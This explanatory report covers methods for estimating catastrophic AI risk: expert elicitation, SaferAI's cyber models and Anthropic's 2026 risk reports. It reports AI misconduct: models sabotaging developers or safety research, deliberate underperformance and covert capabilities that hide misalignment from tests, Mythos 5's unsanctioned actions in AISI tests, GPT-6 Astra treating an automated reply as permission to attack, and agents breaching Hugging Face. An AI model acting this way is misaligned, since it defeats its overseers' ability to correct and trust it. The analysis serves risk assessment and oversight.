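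The protocol is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, learn what the others think and then answer again. SaferAI's experts first made their estimates alone. The organizers then looked for the largest disagreements, and experienced forecasters led an online discussion of them. Afterwards the experts gave their final estimates in private and did not have to agree.

The experts' discussion showed that a range of estimates is hard to interpret without the reasons behind it. Some experts thought AI would bring in few new criminal groups because joining the ransom business depends more on money and reputation than on technical skill. Others expected newcomers to work without established partners. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at getting victims to pay, and many found this hard to judge from a hacking benchmark.

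### Averaging experts who disagree

SaferAI fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers and combined the curves with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each repetition, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, and calculates the yearly damage. The calculation follows a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others.

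Taking all the values from one expert at a time avoids the error that can come from averaging each parameter separately. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 10 percent chance of success each, and another expects 100 attackers with a 1 percent chance each. Both expect one successful attack. The averages would be 55 attackers with a 5.5 percent chance each, or about three successful attacks.

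Because each expert is equally likely to be picked, the simulation's average is the arithmetic mean of what the experts individually expect. The main alternative is the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale. If two experts put the risk from a task at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the results are:

arithmetic mean = (0.001 + 0.000001) / 2 ≈ 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

geometric mean = √(0.001 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000

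The arithmetic mean is 16 times higher than the geometric mean and depends almost entirely on the more worried expert. If the other expert lowered their estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still be about 1 in 2,000, but the geometric mean would fall to 1 in a million. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answered.

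Whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories, one of which is correct, and the developer cannot tell which, then there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000, and the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. If both are instead guessing at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, their errors tend to cancel on a logarithmic scale, so the geometric mean is a better estimate.

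The choice of averaging rule can also reverse the ranking of two tasks. Suppose the same two experts agree that another task carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. This task is five times safer than the disputed one by the arithmetic mean, but about three times more dangerous by the geometric mean. A developer should look at the separate answers and try to find out why the experts disagree. If that fails, the arithmetic mean is the better default, because the catastrophe increment is a probability averaged over everything the developer is unsure about.

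### Results from human and simulated experts

With the AI systems of late 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The amateur's invoice fraud had the largest proportional increase. Expected damage rose further with an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues found no single cause, as AI increased the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they did in different scenarios. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

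In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. However, Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as costs, SaferAI used a curve with this mean:

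mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for damage per attack has a most likely value of $1 million and limits of $0.5 million and $5.5 million, which gives a mean of about $1.7 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the limits to $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean drops by 40 percent, to $1 million, even though no expert has said that AI would make a typical attack less damaging. An analyst can avoid this by having the same experts estimate both the baseline and the AI-assisted value.

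These nine results all rely on simulated experts. SaferAI gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, and asked it to answer as each one. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Only the ransom scenario allows a direct comparison, because both humans and the model assessed it.

The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by at most 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human estimates therefore implied a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were also more lopsided. Their mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values,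 possibly from only one or two experts, strongly influenced it.

The simulated experts differed less from one another than the humans did, and they sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because five profiles of one language model share the same training and probably the same mistakes. Murray and colleagues report that describing the same AI by its score on a different benchmark changed the simulated estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could all still be wrong. Using a model to estimate the risk of its own tasks also requires trusting it, which is a problem for a developer that doubts the model.

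SaferAI advises against using its numbers for decisions without further validation. Its numbers, like most of GovAI's results, also describe expected damage rather than the chance of a catastrophe. The ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty about the average attack, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extreme attacks separately.

### How accurate experts have been

Some of SaferAI's experts handled uncertainty better than others. Experts whose answers are far from the group's should normally give wider ranges, since they have reason to think they might be wrong. Murray and colleagues measured how strongly each expert's distance from the group correlated with the width of their ranges, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. One expert seemed to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

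SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice false baseline values. It changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent them to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, but the test was easy because SaferAI had warned that some values might be false and one of the changes was large, from 90 to 25 percent. The expert called another value, which SaferAI had raised from 50 to 85 percent, "probably a little high" and suggested 60. A reviewer who hadn't been warned might let an error of that size pass.

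Nobody has compared the final estimates with real attacks, so we don't know whether they are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey on biological risk offers a partial test of expert judgement. Its respondents estimated how much the danger of an epidemic would grow if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. The forecasts for computer worms by GovAI's respondents were probably also too slow.

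Experts have also erred in the other direction, by overestimating how much AI would help people in practice. Those surveyed about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but the trial detected no benefit. One trial is limited evidence, but together these cases suggest that experts can underestimate what AI will be able to do while overestimating how much it will help people.

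SaferAI's questions avoid the error about timing because experts estimate what would happen if an AI could solve a certain task, and don't need to predict when one will. The biorisk survey's main result, a fivefold rise in the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic if AI had the capability, avoids it too. But history can't confirm even the survey's baseline of 0.3 percent a year, because 50 years without such an epidemic would hardly distinguish that rate from one ten times lower. The chance of going that long without one is 86 percent at 0.3 percent a year and 99 percent at 0.03 percent a year.

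### The nuclear precedent and the case against decomposition

SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers by pointing to nuclear power. Regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach these barriers, so regulators had to show that such an accident was sufficiently unlikely. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents.

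Critics attacked WASH-1400, and a review group concluded in 1978 that it greatly understated the uncertainty. The commission withdrew part of its support in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island developed from the kind of minor failures that WASH-1400 had identified as major contributors to risk. The method survived, and the commission now uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The precedent is encouraging in one respect for a developer comparing tasks, because the study helped find where the risk lay before anyone could trust its totals.

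The comparison is limited because engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, and those parts do not adapt to the people who maintain them. Attackers and defenders both adapt, and one critic of SaferAI's work argues that this makes its formula misleading. Many more people may attempt attacks if they become more profitable, and companies will spend more on defence as losses mount. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed and treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as independent.

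The same critic would rather show experts the AI system and ask them directly how much damage to expect. The experts could then account for anything they consider important, including things the organizers left out. The critic also argues that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, a model built from the steps hides their disagreement behind the organizers' assumptions.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. When asked a broad question, they may give different numbers because each has a different scenario in mind. Breaking the total into parts also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide where to spend money. SaferAI cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people estimated better when they broke a question into parts, though it accepts that those results may not apply to AI. It has not yet compared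 the two approaches and hopes to use direct estimates to check its models.

That comparison would take little extra effort, since experts who have already given 50 estimates would only need to give one more, for the total. A large gap between their direct estimate and the calculated one would suggest either that the model omits something or that the experts combined the steps badly in their heads. Finding out which would probably be more informative than either number alone.

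SaferAI largely concedes two other objections. The first, raised by critics and some of its own experts, is that the benchmark tasks have little to do with certain steps. Murray and colleagues admit, for instance, that neither of their benchmarks is a good guide to ransom negotiations. The second is the reliance on two benchmarks, which SaferAI calls probably the main limitation of its approach. It is working to add evidence from realistic practice networks, records of AI behaviour and real incidents.

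Murray and colleagues wrote that their method should extend to loss of control, but SaferAI has since also conceded that this risk differs greatly from reactor failure and says it is pursuing a more qualitative approach. There are no past cases from which to estimate a baseline, and there is no agreed list of the steps that would lead to loss of control. SaferAI's models therefore offer little direct help with estimating the misalignment term, although a developer could still use SaferAI's way of questioning experts.

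### Asking about a single task

No published study appears to have asked experts to estimate how much a single AI task adds to catastrophic risk. The procedure described here is a proposal adapted from SaferAI's questions.

A question about a task has to specify four things: the work itself, the access the AI has, the safeguards in place and the period in which harm would count. Otherwise, one expert who hears that an AI will patch a power company's software may imagine it suggesting changes to engineers, and another may imagine it controlling live equipment. A suitable question for the factor h would be:

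*An AI has three months to propose patches for one power company's software. Engineers test each patch before installing it. Suppose the AI has deliberately added a flaw and the flaw has passed the tests. What is the chance that within five years this causes at least $1 billion in damage that would not otherwise have happened?*

Experts would give their lowest, highest and best estimates and their confidence, as in SaferAI's study.

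The question leaves out whether the AI is misaligned and whether sabotage would get past the engineers, because nobody is an expert on the whole increment. People who run power grids can judge h, alignment researchers are better placed to judge q and a, and a control evaluation can bound p. For the output term, security staff could estimate the chance that the results leak, and specialists in the relevant field could estimate what an attacker would gain from them. Separate questions also give people numbers that are easier to judge. Few people have a feel for one in a million, but 10, 5, 2 and 1 percent are more familiar and multiply to the same figure.

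Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If all the errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 81. The developer should therefore also ask experts to estimate the total directly, and look for the cause if their estimate is far from the product.

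A developer with a thousand tasks cannot question experts about each in this detail. It could choose ten anchor tasks that cover the range from safest to most dangerous, obtain full estimates for those, and ask experts only where each remaining task belongs among them. An expert who starts with a middle anchor and halves the remaining range with each comparison needs at most four comparisons to place a task. The remaining 990 tasks would therefore take about 4,000 comparisons, whereas full estimates for all thousand would take about 20,000 numerical answers if each task had five factors and four questions per factor. The results would be coarse, since a task placed between anchors at 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 could be anywhere between the two. Comparisons would work best among tasks that differ in only one or two factors, so that experts don't have to weigh a greater chance of sabotage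 against a smaller chance of misuse.

The developer could test the panel with questions whose answers will soon be known. For example, before AISI tests a new model in its simulated scenarios, experts could predict the share of runs in which it will attempt an attack. Nuclear risk analysts have used such tests to give more weight to experts who do well, whereas SaferAI weights everyone equally. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the true answer only half the time should probably have less influence on the choice of task, although good predictions about test runs would not prove that someone can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

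## Misalignment and weapons on one scale: Anthropic's risk reports of 2026

Expert panels can give a figure for one factor at a time. A developer choosing between tasks also has to weigh misalignment against misuse, and SaferAI's models cover only misuse. Anthropic has assessed both in a series of risk reports since February 2026. The reports treat the whole company as one source of risk and rate each danger in words such as "very low".

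### Four ratings in February

The February report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its own staff use. Anthropic rated four dangers.

| Danger | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with broad access inside an organization tampers with its systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power, or use new technology to pursue dangerous goals | Very low |
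| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain a weapon with a model's help | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The sabotage rating is close to the misalignment term, although in February Anthropic also counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. It later excluded those mistakes. The two weapons ratings concern the output term. Automated research fits neither term neatly, because very fast progress could shift power between countries even if every model followed its instructions.

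Anthropic gave novel weapons the highest rating, although it considers them much harder to make than known weapons and calls the necessary chain of events "highly unlikely". The rating therefore can't reflect probability alone. Anthropic expects that novel weapons would do far more damage and is less sure about every part of the estimate, and either reason could justify a higher rating for a less likely event. A developer who read the four ratings as probabilities might rank the two weapons risks in the wrong order.

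Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. We can therefore infer little from a "very low" rating about the chance of an event that kills 50 people, which would count as catastrophic under California's law.

### Marginal and industry-wide risk

Anthropic considers two kinds of risk for each danger. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Industry-wide risk, which Anthropic also calls "absolute", is the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

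For weapons, one developer's marginal risk can differ greatly from the risk the whole industry adds. Suppose five developers offer equally helpful models, and the availability of at least one of them adds 1 percent a year to the chance of an attack. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers can use the other four, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. All five could truthfully report zero marginal risk even though their models together add 1 percent a year.

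Sabotage works differently because if one company's model doesn't sabotage its developer, another company's model won't do it instead. If each of the five models has a 0.2 percent chance a year of sabotaging its own developer with catastrophic results, each developer's marginal risk is 0.2 percent and the industry-wide risk is again about 1 percent. A company that looked only at marginal risk would worry about sabotage and ignore weapons, although the industry-wide risk from both is the same.

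Anthropic says its February ratings for sabotage, automated research and known weapons apply to both marginal and industry-wide risk. The same rating can fit both if "very low" covers a wide range of probabilities, but then it cannot show how much of the risk comes from Anthropic.

The catastrophe increment resembles marginal risk, but it is calculated by removing a single task rather than all of a company's systems. The industry-wide version is still a useful check on the increment. If a competitor would do the same vaccine research next month, the increment from doing it now is small, but every competitor could make the same argument. Considering what would happen if they all did such work reveals a risk that none of them would find in its own figures.

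### Sabotage as a share of catastrophic risk

The sabotage scenarios in the February report end in outcomes such as corrupted safety research or a hidden flaw in a company's code, which could make a catastrophe more likely later but are not catastrophes themselves. To compare them with weapons, Anthropic needed a way to express how bad it is to raise a probability, which it gives in two footnotes. It prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by, for example, 50 percent or more relative to its earlier level. It counts a 50 percent rise as about half the expected harm of the catastrophe risk itself.

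This follows from the definition of expected harm. If a catastrophe has probability P₀ and would do damage D, the expected harm is P₀ × D. Raising the probability by half adds 0.5 × P₀ × D. In terms of h, the chance that successful sabotage leads to a catastrophe, the footnotes amount to

h = 0.5 × P₀

If the chance of a global catastrophe over the next ten years were 2 percent, h would be 1 percent, and if it were 20 percent, h would be 10 percent. The same act of sabotage would therefore do more harm in a more dangerous world. The 50 percent figure illustrates how serious a scenario has to be for Anthropic to give it priority, and isn't an estimate of what any particular act of sabotage would do.

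The same unit can measure risk from weapons. In GovAI's bioterrorism scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 percent. If such epidemics made up a tenth of all catastrophic risk before AI's contribution, the total would rise from 1.5 to 2.4 percent a year, a proportional increase of 60 percent. Widespread access to that capability would then increase risk slightly more than one successful act of sabotage at Anthropic's example level. In February, Anthropic cited GovAI's report as a sign that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, but did not adopt its numbers.

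### Expected damage from novel weapons

Anthropic's second report, published in August 2026, went further in putting numbers on risk. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, one passage states that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The February report cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that the pandemic would cause $28 trillion in lost output by 2025. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $280 billion a year.

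Anthropic also gave probabilities for novel weapons. Mowshowitz reports that it gave each potential threat actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a finished weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of being used, deliberately or accidentally, within a decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000, and the high ends give 1 in 500. The overall range he reports is ten times higher at both ends, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would follow if there were about ten such actors.

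If the damage were $280 trillion, ten times that of COVID-19, the expected damage would be between $1.4 billion and $560 billion a year. The average depends on how likely each value in the ranges is. If the three factors are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about 1 in 600 per decade, and the expected damage is about $46 billion a year.

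Mowshowitz thinks these probabilities are too low, because Anthropic itself cites evidence that some countries run secret weapons programs, so attempts are probably already under way, and because dangerous pathogens have escaped by accident before. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. For the catastrophe increment, this second point matters more than whether the totals are right. The three factors describe how likely an attack is, but without a second estimate for a world without AI, nobody can tell what share of the risk comes from the model. If AI doubled the chance of success and changed nothing else, its share would be half.

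### The August formula for misalignment

In August, Anthropic also replaced its February argument about sabotage with a formula. The formula defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Anthropic's principles for the model.

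Anthropic then sets aside misalignment that someone engineered deliberately, along with harm by routes it hasn't listed, and argues separately that both risks are low. It divides the remainder into three kinds of misalignment:

- Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it.
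- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

The risk from each kind is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The table shows the level that Anthropic assigns to each factor.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
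|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

These factors overlap with the ones in M = q × a × p × h. The probability corresponds roughly to q, and the unmitigated fraction to p, the chance that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. The expected harm combines how often a misaligned model would attempt something with how bad the result would be. The product of these factors is an amount of harm, whereas M is a probability.

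Because Anthropic's ratings are words rather than numbers, we can't tell which kind of misalignment contributes most to the risk. Suppose, using invented figures and measuring harm as the chance of a catastrophe, that known misalignment is certain to be present, would cause a catastrophe with probability 1 in 100,000 if unmitigated, and has an unmitigated fraction of 10 percent. It then contributes 1 in a million. Suppose context-dependent misalignment contributes the same. Pervasive misalignment might have a probability of only 1 in 1,000, but a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if present and unmitigated, and an unmitigated fraction of 50 percent. It would then contribute 50 in a million, or 96 percent of the total, even though it is the only kind whose probability Anthropic calls "very low". Anthropic didn't rate its chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance were 1 percent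 instead of 10 percent, the total would fall from 52 to 7 in a million.

### Which factors rest on evidence

Anthropic has the most direct evidence for the probability of known misalignment, since it has watched its models misbehave. It rates the resulting harm as low because the models seemed to be trying too hard to finish their tasks and showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own. But when it published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test.

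The estimated probability of pervasive misalignment also has some experimental support. Earlier models with similar training showed no signs of it. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the models misbehaved too openly to escape notice. Anthropic says it is now less confident in this argument because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

All of this assumes that a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment, so Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. For instance, it tested how well they can reason without writing their reasoning down, and they did poorly. But Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. A model that was good at concealment might also do poorly on such tests deliberately.

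The remaining factors depend more on judgement. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. It thinks most of the potential harm would likely be mitigated, because a model would probably need several attempts and staff who noticed one could stop the rest. The formula p/(p + c) for repeated tasks follows the same logic, where c is the chance of catching each attempt, but Anthropic does not publish a value for p or c. It claims that eight routes to harm cover nearly all of the risk because it looked for others and found none of comparable importance.

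### Why "very low" became "low"

The misalignment rating had hardly changed for a year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February 2026 rating was almost identical. The *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) kept "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card, the document released with the model, originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating itself to "low".

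In its August report, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it raised the rating because it was less certain of them. It gave the same explanation in the Mythos 5.1 system card, where it kept the rating at "low".

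Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of risk, even if the central argument still seems right. Suppose Anthropic were 90 percent sure of an argument that the risk was 1 in a million, and thought the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk would be about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the 10 percent chance that the argument was wrong. If the incidents raised that chance to 20 percent, the overall risk would double to about 1 in 5,000, although the estimate based on the argument would still be 1 in a million.

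Another reason Mowshowitz finds the overall rating of "very low" hard to defend is that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined the boundaries between these ratings. He and Anthropic could therefore agree on the probability and still choose different ratings.

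Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft of the report. According to The Next Web, the review called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the rating. A model's review of its own developer's safety case is weak evidence that the case is sound, though its criticism may deserve more weight than its praise. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request an external review of these reports but had not done so.

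### How a gap in the filters changed the weapons rating

The weapons ratings depend heavily on filters meant to block help with biological weapons. In February, Anthropic listed the users it had deliberately exempted from the filters, including up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and people with US security clearances on classified networks. It had missed a much larger group, the contractors who gave feedback on its models through platforms where the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this access, and there were 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, in many cases too lightly to exclude someone with harmful intentions.

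Anthropic used another of its models to search all the messages people had sent in this period, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors' tests of the models' safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractors' tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered topics with both harmless and harmful uses. Finding none in a sample of 30 puts the 95 percent upper bound on the misuse rate at about 9 percent, so up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse. The review also did not measure how many harmful conversations the search missed.

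Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, again without the filters.

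GovAI's model allows a rough estimate of how much risk the gap could have added. With Righetti's central values, helping one randomly chosen science graduate adds about 1 in 6 billion a year to the chance of an epidemic, so helping 50,000 of them for eleven months would add about 7 in a million. The figure would be lower if the AI models gave less help than Righetti assumed, and higher if people who wanted to misuse them had sought out the work. The gap changed r, the chance that hazardous output reaches someone who would use it, but not the AI models' capability. A developer could therefore have measured their uplift perfectly and still underestimated the output term.

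Anthropic also changed the threshold at which it would strengthen its precautions against novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. Readers comparing Anthropic's conclusions over time therefore have to check whether the risk or the threshold has changed.

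### What METR's reviews add

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a rating, even if they can't measure the risk themselves. METR independently reviewed the 2025 pilot report. In March 2026, it reviewed the sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had published both separately and in the February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered some supporting subclaims weak.

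METR was more critical of the section on automated research, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one of the text it first received and one anticipating Anthropic's revisions, and recommends that readers use the original version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers also saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

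The evidence in that section of the February report was thin. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on a set of automated research tasks, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if the score had been below 0.6. The model had also reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in another set. The case that it could not replace such a researcher therefore depended largely on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought it would be able to within three months. Given a sample that small, the share of all staff who disagreed could still be as high as 17 percent. Even if all staff agreed, their answer would only concern what the model can do, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that takes several more steps.

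By August, the evidence was harder to interpret. Model 2, an unreleased system, diagnosed 62.8 percent of the problems in a new test based on Anthropic's past work. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

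### The objection that the formula is an identity

Mowshowitz accepts that the August formula is true but doubts that it is useful. He calls it an accounting identity, because any misalignment must be either known or unknown, and any unknown misalignment must be either pervasive or context-dependent. The formula's division of harm into a probability, an amount and an unmitigated fraction also holds by definition. He thinks nobody knows how to measure these quantities, so writing them down doesn't help estimate the total.

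The same objection applies to M = q × a × p × h, which holds whatever the risk is. A developer can use an identity to find where evidence is missing, but not to learn how large the risk is. Anthropic's version, for instance, makes it clear that the case for low risk from pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on such misalignment being unlikely. It also helps people find out why they disagree. Mowshowitz himself broadly agrees with Anthropic that pervasive misalignment is unlikely, but rejects its claim that such misalignment would probably be mitigated.

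His reason for rejecting that claim also explains how the formula can mislead. If pervasive misalignment existed and nobody knew about it, oversight would already have failed and would probably not prevent the harm either. Estimates of the unmitigated fraction must therefore assume that the misalignment has occurred, because a general impression of how well the safeguards work will be too optimistic.

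An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, the probability of misalignment is 5 percent and 90 percent of the harm goes unmitigated. If it doesn't, the probability of misalignment is 0.1 percent and 10 percent of the harm goes unmitigated. Averaging each factor separately gives a 0.345 percent chance of misalignment and an unmitigated fraction of 14 percent, which multiply to about 0.05 percent. Multiplying within each case before averaging gives the correct figure of about 0.23 percent, nearly five times as much, because the unmitigated fraction is 68 percent when misalignment has occurred.

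Anthropic's claim to have identified the important routes to harm isn't true by definition. Mowshowitz argues that a developer's defences will naturally look good against eight dangers that it chose and prepared for, and that this is weaker evidence about dangers it didn't think of. He thinks OpenAI's summer incidents did not closely resemble those on Anthropic's list, because most of the damage was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A formula with well-estimated factors would still miss such harm if the harm fell outside the listed routes.

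### From company ratings to a choice between tasks

A company-wide rating covers a mixture of tasks, so the average risk per task may not be accurate for any of them. Anthropic expects a substantial share of its sabotage risk to come from using models inside the company, where the models have the most access and could influence how later models are trained. Dividing the company's total risk by its number of tasks would therefore understate the risk from automating safety experiments and overstate the risk from routine office work.

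The total could serve as an upper limit for the kinds of work the company already does. If "low" meant at most 1 in 10,000 a year, no task already included in the assessment could add more than that to the misalignment term. But Anthropic hasn't said what "low" means, and the limit wouldn't apply to a new kind of task. In February, Anthropic listed conditions that would have to remain true for its argument to cover future models. One was that no critical safety research function had become fully automated without at least some informed human participation. The developer's first project, automating safety experiments, could violate that condition, so the developer would need a new assessment before relying on the old rating.

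Anthropic's lists of dangers are more useful than its ratings for comparing the three projects. Two of its eight routes to harm concern safety research, where a model could do persistently poor work or tamper with a few important results. The February report gives a rare estimate for poor work, that deliberate underperformance would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. A single false result could do more harm than that delay. Anthropic's discussion of hidden flaws in code is relevant to the patching project, although it concerns Anthropic's own systems and the developer would be changing other organizations' software. The vaccine project belongs mainly under weapons, where the contractor gap shows the need to check who can see the results.

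The developer still can't rank the projects from this. Since August, Anthropic has rated the risks from both misalignment and biological weapons as "low", but has not claimed that the two probabilities are equal. If "low" could mean anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, one risk could be a hundred times the other.

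## Reconciling units and confidence levels

The five bodies of evidence described so far count different events, divide them by different things and claim different kinds of confidence.

| Case | Event counted | Counted per | Conditions assumed | Confidence claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | An unsanctioned action, or a completed attack in simulation | Test run | Hacking tasks, with the developers' cyber classifiers off | None stated for the July count; the September rates are lower bounds |
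| Uplift trials | Completing laboratory tasks, or points for a written plan | Participant | Safe stand-in tasks, volunteers or contractors, mostly models from 2025 | 95% confidence interval (Hong and colleagues); an undefined ± (Anthropic) |
| GovAI's risk models | Attacks, epidemics, deaths and damage | Year, across society | A hypothetical test result, with the capability widely available | Median and 90% range from simulations (bioterrorism); rough ranges (worms) |
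| SaferAI's cyber models | Damage in dollars | Year, for one scenario | An AI that solves every task up to a given difficulty, with fixed defences | Experts' ranges for the average attack |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Catastrophic harm | Company | The company's current models, uses and safeguards | Mostly words, such as "low" |

### What each conversion assumes

Some unit conversions that look like pure arithmetic depend on assumptions about use. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. They divide a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes that the aircraft flies continuously. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit is once in about 333,000 aircraft-years.

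Converting AISI's rates from test runs to tasks is much harder, because a developer has to estimate how often its own task would put a model in a similar situation. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the July behaviour is in other contexts. The September rates also depend on who answers the model's questions. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. A developer whose staff would refuse permission can't assume the 29 percent rate applies.

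A success rate per run doesn't give an uplift figure either. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts, but Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the model could help a human attacker. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

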